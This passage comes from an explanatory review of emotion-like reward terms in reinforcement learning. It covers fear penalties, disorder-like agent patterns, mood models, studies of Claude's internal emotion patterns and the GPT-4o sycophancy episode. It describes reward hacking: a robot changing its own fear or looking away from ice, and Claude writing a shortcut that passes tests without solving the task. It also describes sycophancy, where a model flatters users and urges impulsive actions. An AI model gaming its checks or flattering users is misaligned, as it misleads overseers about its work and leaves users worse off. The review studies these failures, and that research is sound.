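At the strength of 0.5 used in the Atari games, spending 2 percent of the time in danger allows a loss of at most 0.01. At the strength of 40 used on the hill, 1 percent allows a loss of up to 0.4, out of a possible 1. The guarantee is weakest where the greatest reward lies beside the greatest danger, and the hill was built that way.

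A second theorem covers errors in the fear model, which matter less as the number of examples grows, but its guarantee is weak in practice. The proof bounds the error rate by 3,200 times a measure of the model's complexity, divided by the number of examples. If that measure is 1,000, the bound falls below 100% only with more than 3.2 million examples.

The scores also tend to exaggerate danger, because the program draws half the training examples from the store of dangerous states, however rare catastrophes are. If 1 percent of all stored states are dangerous, a state that precedes a catastrophe on 1 percent of visits gets a score of about 0.5. The exaggerated score may be useful for an agent that needs a strong warning, but the penalty does not reflect the actual risk.

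The fear radius also matters. When balancing a pole on a cart, some agents with a short radius kept failing because their fear models predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the pole was already bound to fall. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20, which gave the agent time to recover. But a wider radius covers more states, so the best policy is likely to spend more time inside it, which weakens the guarantee.

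In three Atari games, the fearful agents scored higher than ordinary ones, and in *Asteroids* they also lost fewer lives. In *Seaquest*, a game about a diver who shoots fish, the fear penalty was meant to make the agents safer, but they scored more and died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agents may have found a region where they could score more by giving up lives.

The method needs someone to label catastrophes and learns only from those that have happened. It could help a game-playing agent or a simulated car but could not prevent a robot's first serious accident. Research on fear-based rewards has continued, for example in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025).

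### Seven ways to distort one agent

In the largest of these experiments, *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Prasad deliberately made the emotional terms fail, changing one at a time to produce behaviour resembling seven psychological disorders. The agent comes from *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed, 2024), where it imitated anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Prasad criticises that earlier work for labelling the behaviour only after seeing it and for reporting single runs. For the new study, Prasad fixed the measures in advance and trained ten agents for each setting, or thirty for anxiety.

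The agent computes six appraisals: relevance, goal congruence, certainty, novelty, coping potential and anticipation. These feed into the part of the network that estimates how well the agent is doing. The names only loosely describe what the appraisals measure. Certainty and novelty, for example, are both calculated from the probabilities of the agent's three possible actions. When one action has a probability of 98 percent, certainty is 0.90 and novelty is 0.66. When all three are equally likely, certainty is 0.48 and novelty is 0. The agent can rate a familiar square as novel because it strongly favors one action there.

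Coping potential is the share of threats that are out of view. If $k$ of $n$ threats are in view, the rewards for the anxious and manic agents are

$$r_{\text{task}} - w\,\frac{k}{n} \;\text{(anxiety)}, \qquad r_{\text{task}} - w\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right) \;\text{(mania)}.$$

For the other patterns, Prasad left the appraisals out of the reward and either added a bonus or a cost directly or lowered the discount factor. The table gives the results for a standard agent and for four increasing doses of each change.

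| Pattern | Change | Measure | Standard agent | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty for threats in view | Choice of the risky goal | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Mania | Penalty for threats out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Checking | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
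| Depression | Cost of moving forward | Share of forward moves | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Impulsivity | Lower discount factor | Choice of the nearer, smaller reward | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Addiction | Bonus on a "drug" square | Time on that square | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Shock on the short route | Distance from the shock | 2.20 | 2.99 | 3.22 | 3.88 | 5.76 |

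The anxiety experiment used a world with two goals. The more valuable one lay behind a corridor lined with lava, and the other was worth 15 percent as much but had a safe approach. As the penalty rose, the agents switched to the safe goal and still completed the task.

Prasad describes every pattern as graded, which fits the checking and anxiety results, but the depression and addiction results look more like the abrupt switches that a weighted sum can cause. A penalty of 0.02 per forward move hardly affected the agent, but one of 0.05 stopped it moving altogether, like the simulated car that stayed in its valley.

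The addiction result occurs because the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly but reach the goal only once. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, a bonus of 0.05 on every step is worth 5, far more than a goal worth 1. A time limit lowers the total value of the repeated bonus, which may be why a bonus of 0.02 did not addict the agents. At 0.05, near the threshold, they spent half their time on the drug square.

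The mania death rate of 0.70 comes from a world with a narrow gap in a wall of lava. At the same dose, the rate was 1.00 in two other worlds and 0.00 in the world with two goals.

The manic agents may have been escaping the penalty as well as seeking danger, since death ends the penalty. Suppose a quarter of the threats are in view and $w$ is 0.3, so that the penalty is 0.225 per step. Without discounting, reaching a goal worth 1 in ten steps gives a total reward of −1.25, while walking into lava three steps away gives about −0.68 if the lava carries no penalty of its own. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation still favours the lava at a discount factor of 0.8, but Prasad's manic agents stopped dying when the discount factor was lowered to that level. Prasad's explanation is that reaching the lava takes several committed steps, which a shortsighted agent won't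 make.

### How the checking bonus became gradual

Prasad needed three attempts to produce the checking pattern. Prasad first penalised low certainty, reasoning that doubt leads to checking, but the agents checked less because the penalty encouraged them to be decisive. Prasad then gave a fixed bonus for each return to a checkpoint. The agents ignored the bonus until it reached a certain size, after which they did nothing but collect it.

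The version that worked halves the bonus each time the agent returns within an episode. At a dose of 0.4, the bonuses are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and their total never exceeds 0.8. If each check takes two steps, the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, each check reduces the goal's discounted value by about 0.02, so five checks are worthwhile and the sixth is not. Doubling the dose makes only one more check worthwhile. With halving, behaviour therefore changes gradually with the dose instead of all at once, much as a shrinking novelty bonus eventually lets an agent move on.

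### What was built in and what emerged

The training reward favors avoiding penalties and collecting bonuses, so the dose results mainly confirm that the agents learned to do so. Prasad accepts this and puts more weight on effects that no reward term directly encodes, but some of those also follow more directly from the reward design than they seem to.

Prasad compared the distorted agents with four controls: a standard agent, one with random numbers in place of appraisals, one with a novelty bonus, and one with appraisals but no emotional term in the reward. None of the controls reproduced a full pattern, although the agent with the novelty bonus had a checking rate of 0.14 in the lava-gap world, close to the 0.16 produced by a mild checking dose. The agent with appraisals but no emotional term chose the risky goal 53 percent of the time, which is a fairer baseline for the anxiety results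 than the standard agent's 73 percent. Against that baseline, the lowest anxiety dose, at 43 percent, is hard to tell from no dose.

The rule for including runs also has a problem. Prasad analyzed symptoms only in agents that solved the task in at least half their episodes, but agents that died every time or never moved forward cannot have met that condition.

Prasad also tested whether any penalty of the same size would cause anxiety, by keeping the highest dose but shuffling the appraisals between situations, replacing them with random numbers, or using a different appraisal. With the correct appraisal, the agents always avoided the risky goal and stayed 6.6 squares from the threats on average. With the altered versions, they avoided the risky goal at most 20 percent of the time and stayed 3.0 to 3.5 squares away.

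The test shows that the penalty has to depend on what the agent sees, but not that the agent needs any richer appraisal, because the anxiety term is just a fixed penalty for each visible threat. The results were weaker for mania, and the test showed no effect for either pattern in the lava-gap world, where the corridor is too narrow for the distance to vary.

Prasad also mapped the seven patterns on two axes, pursuing rewards and avoiding threats, and described mania as the mirror image of anxiety. The anxiety and mania penalties add up to the constant $w$, which builds in a tendency towards opposite behaviour. On the map, however, anxiety is at (0, 1) and mania is at (1, −0.2), so their directions are closer to perpendicular than to opposite. An analysis that did not use these axes separated the patterns moderately well, with a score of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1.

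Designers cannot predict the effect of several emotional terms together by testing each one alone and adding up the results. Severe depression hid anxiety, because an agent that never moves cannot choose between two goals. Adding impulsivity to mania reduced the death rate from as much as 0.82 to zero.

Prasad tried to reproduce three of the patterns in a three-dimensional world, with an agent that saw only images and had no appraisals. The movement penalty again stopped the agent, and the drug bonus again captured it. The anxiety test failed because even the undistorted agent always took the safe route. The main text reports five runs per setting and no effect of the drug bonus on movement, but the appendix reports three runs and a fall in forward moves from 73 to 47 percent at the lowest dose. The claim that each change affects only its own symptom is therefore less well supported than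 the finding that the drug bonus captures the agent.

These worlds are too small to show how often such failures would occur in practice. Each agent had one simple task, and Prasad chose the dose ranges partly so that the patterns would appear. The results also do not show that the patterns share a cause with human disorders. Prasad calls the patterns computational analogies and has not compared them with data from people or animals.

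### Patterns that outlast their cause

Prasad also continued training the most severely affected agents without the added term. Mania, checking and addiction disappeared. In matched agents that kept the term, the death rate was 0.53, the checking rate was 0.23 and the time on the drug square was 0.68.

The other four patterns persisted wholly or in part. Agents with the depression pattern moved forward only 20 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a standard agent. The impulsive agents never chose the larger, later reward. For anxiety and post-traumatic stress, the average use of the feared route was 0.20, with a margin of error of 0.39. Five runs would give exactly these figures if one recovered completely and the other four did not recover at all.

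Once the term was removed, the training reward was the plain task reward, and the best policy was to take the valuable goal. The anxious agents kept earning a little from the safe goal, so they never tried the corridor again. Like the agent with an aspiration of −0.1, they had stopped exploring too early. Depression and impulsivity also persisted, though neither involves avoiding a threat, so Prasad's distinction between distorted rewards and learned avoidance does not fully explain which patterns persist. In all the persistent patterns, the agent no longer had experiences that could change its policy.

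A bonus for taking the feared route did not help, because the agents never went there and so never received it. Prasad then penalised the safe route and reduced the penalty to zero during training. In tests after training, without any added reward terms, agents with the anxiety pattern chose the feared route 93 percent of the time over 15 runs, and those with the post-traumatic pattern chose it 90 percent of the time over 10 runs.

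The patterns were much easier to create than to remove. Healthy agents developed each of the seven in recognisable form after a quarter of the usual training, and anxiety and post-traumatic stress reached nearly their full strength. So if an agent keeps learning while its emotions rise and fall, temporary fear could leave it avoiding a useful route long after the fear has gone.

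## When mood changes how much a reward counts

Some of Prasad's agents kept avoiding a route long after the fear term that taught them to avoid it was gone. A mood that scales an agent's rewards can have similarly lasting effects, because what the agent learns in a good mood is based on inflated rewards. A good mood can also strengthen itself by making a reward seem larger, so that the reward comes as a pleasant surprise and improves the mood further.

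### A loop between surprise and mood

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, modelled this loop to explain why some people's moods swing. Their simulated learner has an estimate $v$ of how much reward to expect, a running average $h$ of its recent surprises, and a mood $m$ between −1 and 1. Each time it receives a reward $r$, it makes four calculations:

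$$r_{\text{perceived}} = r f^{\,m}, \qquad \delta = r_{\text{perceived}} - v,$$

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta_h(\delta - h) \;\text{ with }\; m = \tanh h, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \eta_v \delta.$$

The mood first scales the reward. The surprise $\delta$ is the gap between this perceived reward and the estimate, and it updates the mood at rate $\eta_h$ and the estimate at rate $\eta_v$. The tanh function keeps $h$ between −1 and 1. The constant $f$ sets how strongly mood affects the reward. Mood has no effect when $f$ is 1, and a good mood enlarges the reward when $f$ is above 1 and shrinks it when $f$ is below 1.

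Suppose the reward is always 10, $f$ is 1.2 and both rates are 0.1. The learner perceives the reward as 12 in the best possible mood and about 8.3 in the worst. If the estimate and the mood both start at 0, the first reward exceeds the estimate by 10, which raises the mood to 0.76, so the second reward counts as 11.5. The mood stays high while the estimate climbs past 10, reaching about 11.6 after some 35 rewards. By then the perceived reward no longer exceeds the estimate, so the mood fades and the perceived reward drops below the estimate. The mood then turns bad, the reward starts to count as less than 10, and the estimate falls to about 9.2 before the perceived reward exceeds it again.

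Eldar and Niv ran this case for 500 rewards and report that the estimate and the mood kept oscillating. They also worked out when such swings must continue. The only point at which nothing changes is $v = r$ with a neutral mood. Near that point, a small rise in $h$ raises the perceived reward by $r \ln f$ times as much, which pushes $h$ up further. The fading of old surprises and the learning of new estimates both pull it back. The push wins when $\eta_h r \ln f$ is greater than $\eta_h + \eta_v$, or

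$$f > e^{\frac{1}{r}\left(1 + \frac{\eta_v}{\eta_h}\right)}.$$

Above this threshold the learner never settles, but the limits on mood keep the swings from growing forever.

For a reward of 10 and equal rates, the threshold is about 1.22, so the published example with $f$ at 1.2 falls just short of it. Calculated from the printed equations, the swings at 1.2 fade slowly, while at 1.3 they go on indefinitely. The discrepancy is small and leaves the argument intact. The formula also shows how much depends on choices that a designer might think harmless:

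| Reward | Rate for estimates | Rate for mood | Threshold for $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.39 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.16 |

Multiplying every reward by ten normally leaves the best policy as it was. Here it can turn a steady learner into an unstable one.

The effect of scaling rewards by mood also depends on the reward's sign. If the learner receives only penalties, a good mood makes them larger, so a penalty of 10 counts as 12. A pleasant surprise then makes later outcomes seem worse, which steadies the mood. If a task has both rewards and penalties, mood amplifies itself in some parts of the task and damps itself in others.

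Adding mood to the reward instead of multiplying by it doesn't remove the cycle. Eldar and Niv found similar swings with additive mood, with mood that had no limits, and with several states that had random rewards. If the perceived reward is $r + bm$, the same calculation gives a threshold of $b = 1 + \eta_v/\eta_h$, which is 2 when the rates are equal, whatever the size of the reward.

The cycle needs a surprise to start. If the reward is 10 and the learner's estimate is already 10, it perceives exactly 10. Its mood is neutral, its estimate is correct, and neither changes. If the reward then changes to 11, the swings can begin. Such surprises are constant in most reinforcement learning tasks, since the agent starts with poor estimates and many outcomes are random.

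Wrong estimates start to matter when the agent chooses between options it learned about in different moods. With $f$ at 1.2, an option worth 10 that the agent tried only in the worst mood gets an estimate of 8.3, and an option worth 9 that it tried only in the best mood gets 10.8. The agent then prefers the worse option, and if it stops trying the better one, it never corrects the error.

### A win on the wheel of fortune

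Eldar and Niv tested for this effect in 56 people. The participants chose between two slot machines at a time, each of which paid 25 cents with a probability of 20, 40 or 60 percent, and learned by trial and error which machines paid most often. Half of them then won $7 on a wheel of fortune, and the other half lost $7. The researchers had fixed these results in advance. After two more games with new machines, the participants chose between machines from different games without seeing whether they had won, so they had to rely on what they had learned earlier.

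On a scale from −5 to 5, winners felt 0.38 better in the game after the draw and losers felt 0.97 worse. The difference was no longer statistically significant by the following game. Among people whose questionnaire answers indicated unstable moods, winners later favoured the machines they had encountered after the draw, and losers favoured those from before it. People with stable moods showed no such bias.

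The draw didn't affect participants' estimates of how often each machine paid. This supports the idea that mood changed how much a win counted, as in the model. Brain scans of 25 participants were consistent with this idea. In those with unstable moods, the striatum, a region whose activity follows reward surprises, responded more strongly to wins after a lucky draw and more weakly after an unlucky one.

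The evidence for the loop itself is weaker. The effect on choices was barely statistically significant in each of two groups, of 30 and 26 people. When Eldar and Niv estimated $f$ for each person, its correlation with unstable mood was 0.30, which leaves about nine tenths of the variation unexplained. They also consider an explanation without mood, in which people value each extra dollar more once they have won some. They think this unlikely because it contradicts much economic research and doesn't explain why only people with unstable moods showed the effect.

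Eldar and Niv acknowledge that a single win or loss isn't enough to show a cycle. Real mood cycles usually take months, and a proper test would follow people through many mood-changing events. The oscillation has been proven only for the equations and remains a hypothesis about people.

There is also some doubt about whether reward surprises drive human mood. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020), the possible rewards strongly influenced what people chose but did not determine how happy they were. Their happiness followed what they were learning about the structure of the task. The researchers expect that happiness would follow rewards in a task where people had to learn the rewards' changing sizes. An engineer can still build an agent whose mood depends on reward surprises, but resemblance to human mood is a weak argument for doing so.

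### Mood as momentum

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) argue in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* that people may benefit from moods that distort values, because the distortion can make learning more efficient when rewards in different places rise and fall together. An animal looking for fruit could learn each tree's yield separately, but after heavy rain all the trees may bear more. Several pleasant surprises in a row put the animal in a good mood, which makes the next few rewards count for more, so its estimates for the remaining trees rise faster than they would from each tree's fruit alone.

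The same applies when one increase predicts another, as in spring. Suppose a reward rises by 0.1 at each step and the learner corrects a tenth of its error each time. Without a mood, its estimate trails the reward by 1. Now suppose it adds its mood to the perceived reward, with $b$ at 1, half the threshold for lasting swings. The steady surprise of 1 holds the mood at 0.76, so the estimate trails by only 0.24. When the reward stops rising, the estimate briefly overshoots and then settles.

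On this account, a mood should last only until the estimates have caught up. Eldar and colleagues describe how it can last longer than is useful, or respond to a run of luck as if it were momentum. They also describe how mood can stay permanently low without any cycle. For example, a learner might toss a coin for a reward of 1 or 0, and correct 10 percent of its error after a pleasant surprise but only 5 percent after an unpleasant one. If mood didn't affect the reward, the learner's estimate would hover around two thirds, although the average reward is one half. Its average disappointment would be about 0.17 per toss, and more experience wouldn't reduce it.

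Eldar and colleagues present this as a theory of what mood is for. Part of it is well supported. They cite a study in which happiness depended on whether things were going better than expected, and a smartphone experiment with 18,420 people repeated the result. Their claim that moods speed up learning in natural environments rests on a mathematical argument, which shows that a bias of this form can be derived as an estimate of average reward and its momentum. For an artificial agent, this argument makes mood worth trying when rewards share a common cause, but gives no reason to expect a benefit when they vary independently.

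Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2021), in *A model of mood as integrated advantage*, propose a different quantity for mood to track. The advantage of an action is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the average for the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

If an agent chooses equally often between actions worth 10 and 8, the average is 9 and the advantages are +1 and −1. A windfall that arrives whatever the agent does is a surprise, but it doesn't change how much better one action is than the other. A mood based on advantage therefore reflects how well the agent is acting more than how favorable its circumstances are. Bennett and colleagues still let mood and experience influence each other, so changing the input to mood doesn't by itself rule out feedback.

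Researchers haven't settled on one model. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026) fits several variants to individual people, including some in which good and bad outcomes affect mood by different amounts. The variants also let mood drift steadily over time, whatever happens in the task.

### Moods that change the balance between goals

In Eldar and Niv's model, mood affects choices only through what the learner has learned. *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* (2023) reports a more direct effect. The researchers shifted people's moods with feedback unrelated to the outcomes of their choices. In a better mood, people decided faster and were more willing to choose options that offered a larger reward but involved more risk, delay or effort. The researchers model this as a bonus that a good mood adds to those options.

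An agent can imitate such a shift by letting its emotional state $e$ set the weights in its training reward. For example, suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge or take a road. The bridge earns 10 for a fast delivery but causes one bump on average, and the road earns 6 with no bumps. When the robot is calm, a bump has a weight of 2, so the bridge is worth 8 and the robot should take it. When the robot is afraid, a bump has a weight of 6, so the bridge is worth 4 and the robot should take the road.

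Now suppose the robot's learning algorithm receives the weighted reward but has no access to the fear variable. The same bridge earns 8 on some days and 4 on others, and the algorithm learns the average. If the robot was afraid on a quarter of its crossings during training, the average is 7, and it crosses the bridge even when afraid. If it was afraid on three quarters of them, the average is 5, and it takes the road even when calm. Two otherwise identical robots can therefore learn opposite preferences because one was afraid more often during training.

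The remedy is to include the emotional state in what the agent observes. The agent then learns about the pair $(s, e)$ instead of $s$ alone, and the weighted reward becomes an ordinary fixed reward on these larger states. The robot can learn to cross when calm and go round when afraid. Its history still matters, but only through its effect on the robot's current mood.

This works well if fear depends on things like ice or recent bumps, but less well if mood depends on surprise, because whether an outcome is surprising depends on the agent's current estimates. Two agents in the same place and the same mood can receive the same reward and end up in different moods because one expected more than the other. The rules governing mood therefore change as the agent learns. Dubey and colleagues similarly warn that the values learned from their aspiration-based rewards can differ greatly from the objective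 ones, which becomes a problem if the reward's settings change over time.

Even a robot that can observe its own mood can go wrong if it plans as though that mood will last. It sets off for the bridge while its fear is low, then turns back towards the road when the sight of the water raises its fear. On the way, its fear falls and it prefers the bridge again. With fixed reward weights, it would have picked one route and kept to it. A robot that has learned how its fear changes can predict the reversal and take the road from the start.

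### Managing the mood instead of the task

An agent that knows how its mood changes can also exploit those changes. Suppose the delivery robot arrives at the bridge afraid, and its fear fades if it waits for three steps. Crossing at once is worth 4 and taking the road is worth 6. Once the fear has faded, the bumps no longer reduce its reward and crossing is worth 8. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting and then crossing is worth $0.95^3 \times 8 \approx 6.9$, so the robot does best by waiting.

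Waiting was sensible if the robot feared ice that melts within three steps. But if the ice is still there and each bump really reduces the value to the owner by 6, the crossing is worth 4 to the owner, and the road would have been worth 6. The robot has then raised its training reward by changing its own fear while doing worse on the intended objective, which is reward hacking. Turning its camera away from the ice would have the same effect, much as Amodei's imagined office robot closed its eyes to avoid seeing the mess.

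An agent can also have an incentive to stay in a bad mood. Under Eldar and Niv's scaling, a step penalty of −1 counts as −0.83 in the worst mood, so an agent that receives only penalties loses less by staying disappointed. Dubey and colleagues describe aspirations as a lever for the brain to pull on itself. The experimenters set the aspiration in their design, but an agent that could lower its own from 0.9 to 0 would similarly gain 0.9 in the comparison term at every step without finding any more food.

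These calculations show that managing the mood would earn more reward, but not that a learning algorithm would discover how to do it. The mood experiments described here did not test for this. In the main simulation by Eldar and Niv, the learner received the same reward every time and had no actions to choose. An agent also needs some foresight to benefit. With a discount factor of 0.5, waiting at the bridge would be worth only 1, and the robot would take the road.

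Hiding the mood from the agent is not a reliable defence. Many algorithms reinforce whatever actions came before a high total reward. If waiting was usually followed by a calmer crossing, which earned more reward, such an algorithm can learn to wait without any record of the mood.

### Emotion representations inside Claude

A language model can have internal states that resemble emotions even though no designer put an emotion into its reward. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories, and extracted a typical pattern for each emotion. The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, the pattern for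 "afraid" grew stronger as the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking increased.

The team then artificially strengthened individual patterns to see what changed, a technique known as steering. In one test, the model chose between pairs of activities. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's preference score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On this scale, which is also used to rank chess players, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile".

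Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes tests using programming tasks with no honest solution. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. It found a mathematical property that all the test lists shared and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The pattern for "desperate" rose with each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut had passed the tests. Across a set of such tasks, steering the model towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it.

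Steering is better evidence than the pattern's rise and fall because it shows that the pattern influences behaviour. It doesn't show that the language model cheats to relieve its desperation, the way the robot at the bridge waits to lose its fear. The patterns also differ from the moods in Eldar and Niv's model. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the language model's activity. The patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including the emotions of fictional characters, although the language model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation. The results also don't imply that the language model feels anything.

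This research concerns internal states, not reward design. The team altered the activity of an already trained model, and "reward hacking" here means passing the tests without solving the problem. The results still show that an emotion-like state can push a system towards cheating when its instructions and the tests stay the same.

The cheating was sometimes hard to see coming. Weakening the "calm" pattern increased cheating and filled the model's reasoning with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Anthropic suggests monitoring the patterns as an early warning. It also advises against training models to suppress emotional language, since they might learn to hide the underlying state instead of losing it.

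## Rewarding an agent for how people feel

The emotional variables discussed so far mostly belong to the agent, but designers can also reward an agent for how the people it deals with feel. This seems closer to the intended objective because good help often leaves people feeling better. However, an agent can often change a feeling more easily than the situation that caused it.

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that they have an exam tomorrow and haven't opened the book. If the chatbot says they will do fine, their mood rises from 40 to 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. If it suggests two chapters to read tonight, their mood rises only to 55. A chatbot whose reward is the user's final mood divided by 100 earns 0.80 for the reassurance and 0.55 for the advice, regardless of how the exam goes.

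### What each measurement leaves out

One measurable part of a feeling is its intensity, called arousal. Researchers estimate it from bodily signals such as heart rate or from people's own ratings. Terror and delight can both produce high arousal, so a reward for arousal doesn't distinguish between them.

Emotion labels, such as "happy" or "angry", do make that distinction. A program can learn to predict them from faces, voices or bodily signals, but it may mistake a polite smile for happiness. Even with correct labels, the reassurance in the exam example would earn more reward, because the student really is happier.

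Thumbs-up ratings measure approval, and they come only from users who choose to click, usually before anyone knows how the advice turned out. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, warns that models trained on ratings that favour affirmation learn to confuse supporting people with endorsing their beliefs. Li and colleagues add in their survey of artificial emotion that such ratings preserve the emotional norms of the time and culture in which people gave them.

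A developer can also replace the person with a language model that simulates a user and outputs that user's mood after each reply. This is cheap and gives a score for every conversation, but the score is only one model's estimate of how an imaginary person would feel.

### Games with a reward for excitement

Computer games offer a simple setting for studying such rewards, because the game score shows how well the agent is doing. Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021), in *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect*, trained agents on a game in which a runner dodges obstacles and collects coins. They used recordings of 112 play sessions in which players had rated their own arousal. At each moment, the program found a recorded game state similar to the agent's and looked up the arousal that the player had reported there. The arousal reward $R_a$ was higher the closer this figure came to the average player's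 arousal at that point in the game. With $R_b$ for the game score, the training reward was

$$R = \lambda R_a + (1-\lambda) R_b.$$

The table gives averages over five runs. The best possible value in each column is 1.

| Agent | Game score | Match with human arousal |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 0.69 | 0.76 |
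| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Random actions | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Average human | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The agent still scored about as well as a human with three quarters of the weight on arousal, but its score collapsed when all the weight was on arousal. The team had scaled both rewards to run from 0 to 1 so that neither would count for more than intended, but an agent that acted at random already earned 0.75 for arousal. Training could therefore change the arousal reward by only a few hundredths, but the score reward by about 0.75.

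This explains why the weight seemed to matter so little until $\lambda$ reached 1. Compared with the behaviour at $\lambda = 0.75$, the behaviour at $\lambda = 1$ gains 0.03 on arousal and loses 0.44 on score, so the weighted sum favours it only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.94. A designer who tried only the first four settings could easily conclude that the arousal reward was harmless.

Arousal worked less well as a reward when the agent had to maximise it instead of matching it. In the racing game mentioned earlier, Barthet and colleagues trained one agent to maximise its score and another to maximise the arousal that players had reported in similar situations. The first agent averaged 12.3 out of a possible 16 points, and the second averaged 3.0. The second agent swerved without reason, spent 60 percent of its time off the road and did not finish a lap. The researchers suspect that players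 rated their own mistakes as highly arousing because they were frustrating, and that the agent therefore recreated them.

A third agent scored 11.0, although it was trained only to match the average arousal of 27 expert players. Agents trained to match the arousal of weak players did not become competent drivers. The experts' arousal probably helped because it rose and fell with events that occur when someone drives well. *Generative Personas That Behave and Experience Like Humans* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) used the same formula to combine imitation of people's driving with imitation of their arousal. For some groups of players, rewarding an agent for matching arousal seemed to produce better driving than rewarding it for matching behaviour.

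Arousal could also help without being part of the reward. In *Play with Emotion*, Barthet and colleagues rewarded the agent only for its score, but let the match with the experts' arousal influence which game states it explored from. The average score rose from 12.3 to 13.3. This is a small gain from three runs, but the agent had no reason to give up points for excitement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

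On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

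OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

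Adding a reward can weaken another without anyone lowering its weight. Suppose the primary signal rates an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and two changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.6. With either change alone, the honest reply still wins by 0.4. With both, the flattering reply wins by 0.2. A team that tests the changes one at a time will not see the reversal. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.)

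OpenAI's tests before the release also failed to stop it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and users' preferences, and if users reward flattery during training, they are likely to reward it in a trial too.

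OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned an optional early testing phase. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, change its training and give users more control over the model's personality. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch some advice that pleases users at first and disappoints them later, but it is still a measure of approval.

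The two accounts differ slightly on how OpenAI used thumbs ratings. The first says OpenAI already used them to teach its models, and that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. The second says the update introduced a new reward signal based on the ratings. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, but neither account says whether it had.

OpenAI established that the update made the model more sycophantic, but not which change was responsible. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish a comparison with the same model trained without the thumbs signal. It also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The common claim that thumbs-up ratings caused the episode is therefore plausible but unproven.

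### When approval favours flattery

Later research makes that explanation more plausible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers. It proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 replies flatter the user, but 4 of the 10 highest-reward replies do. Training the model to write more replies like those ten pushes the rate of flattery from 10 percent towards 40 percent. This can happen even if flattering replies earn less reward on average than honest ones.

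The paper also identifies a bias in people's ratings that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. A developer could therefore look for the problem before training by sampling the original model's replies.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds some evidence from real users. It examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might leave users less in charge of their own beliefs or decisions. Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than conversations in general. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. The result therefore shows that users can approve of conversations that might reduce their independence, but not that they preferred the harmful part.

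### Models that learn whom to mislead

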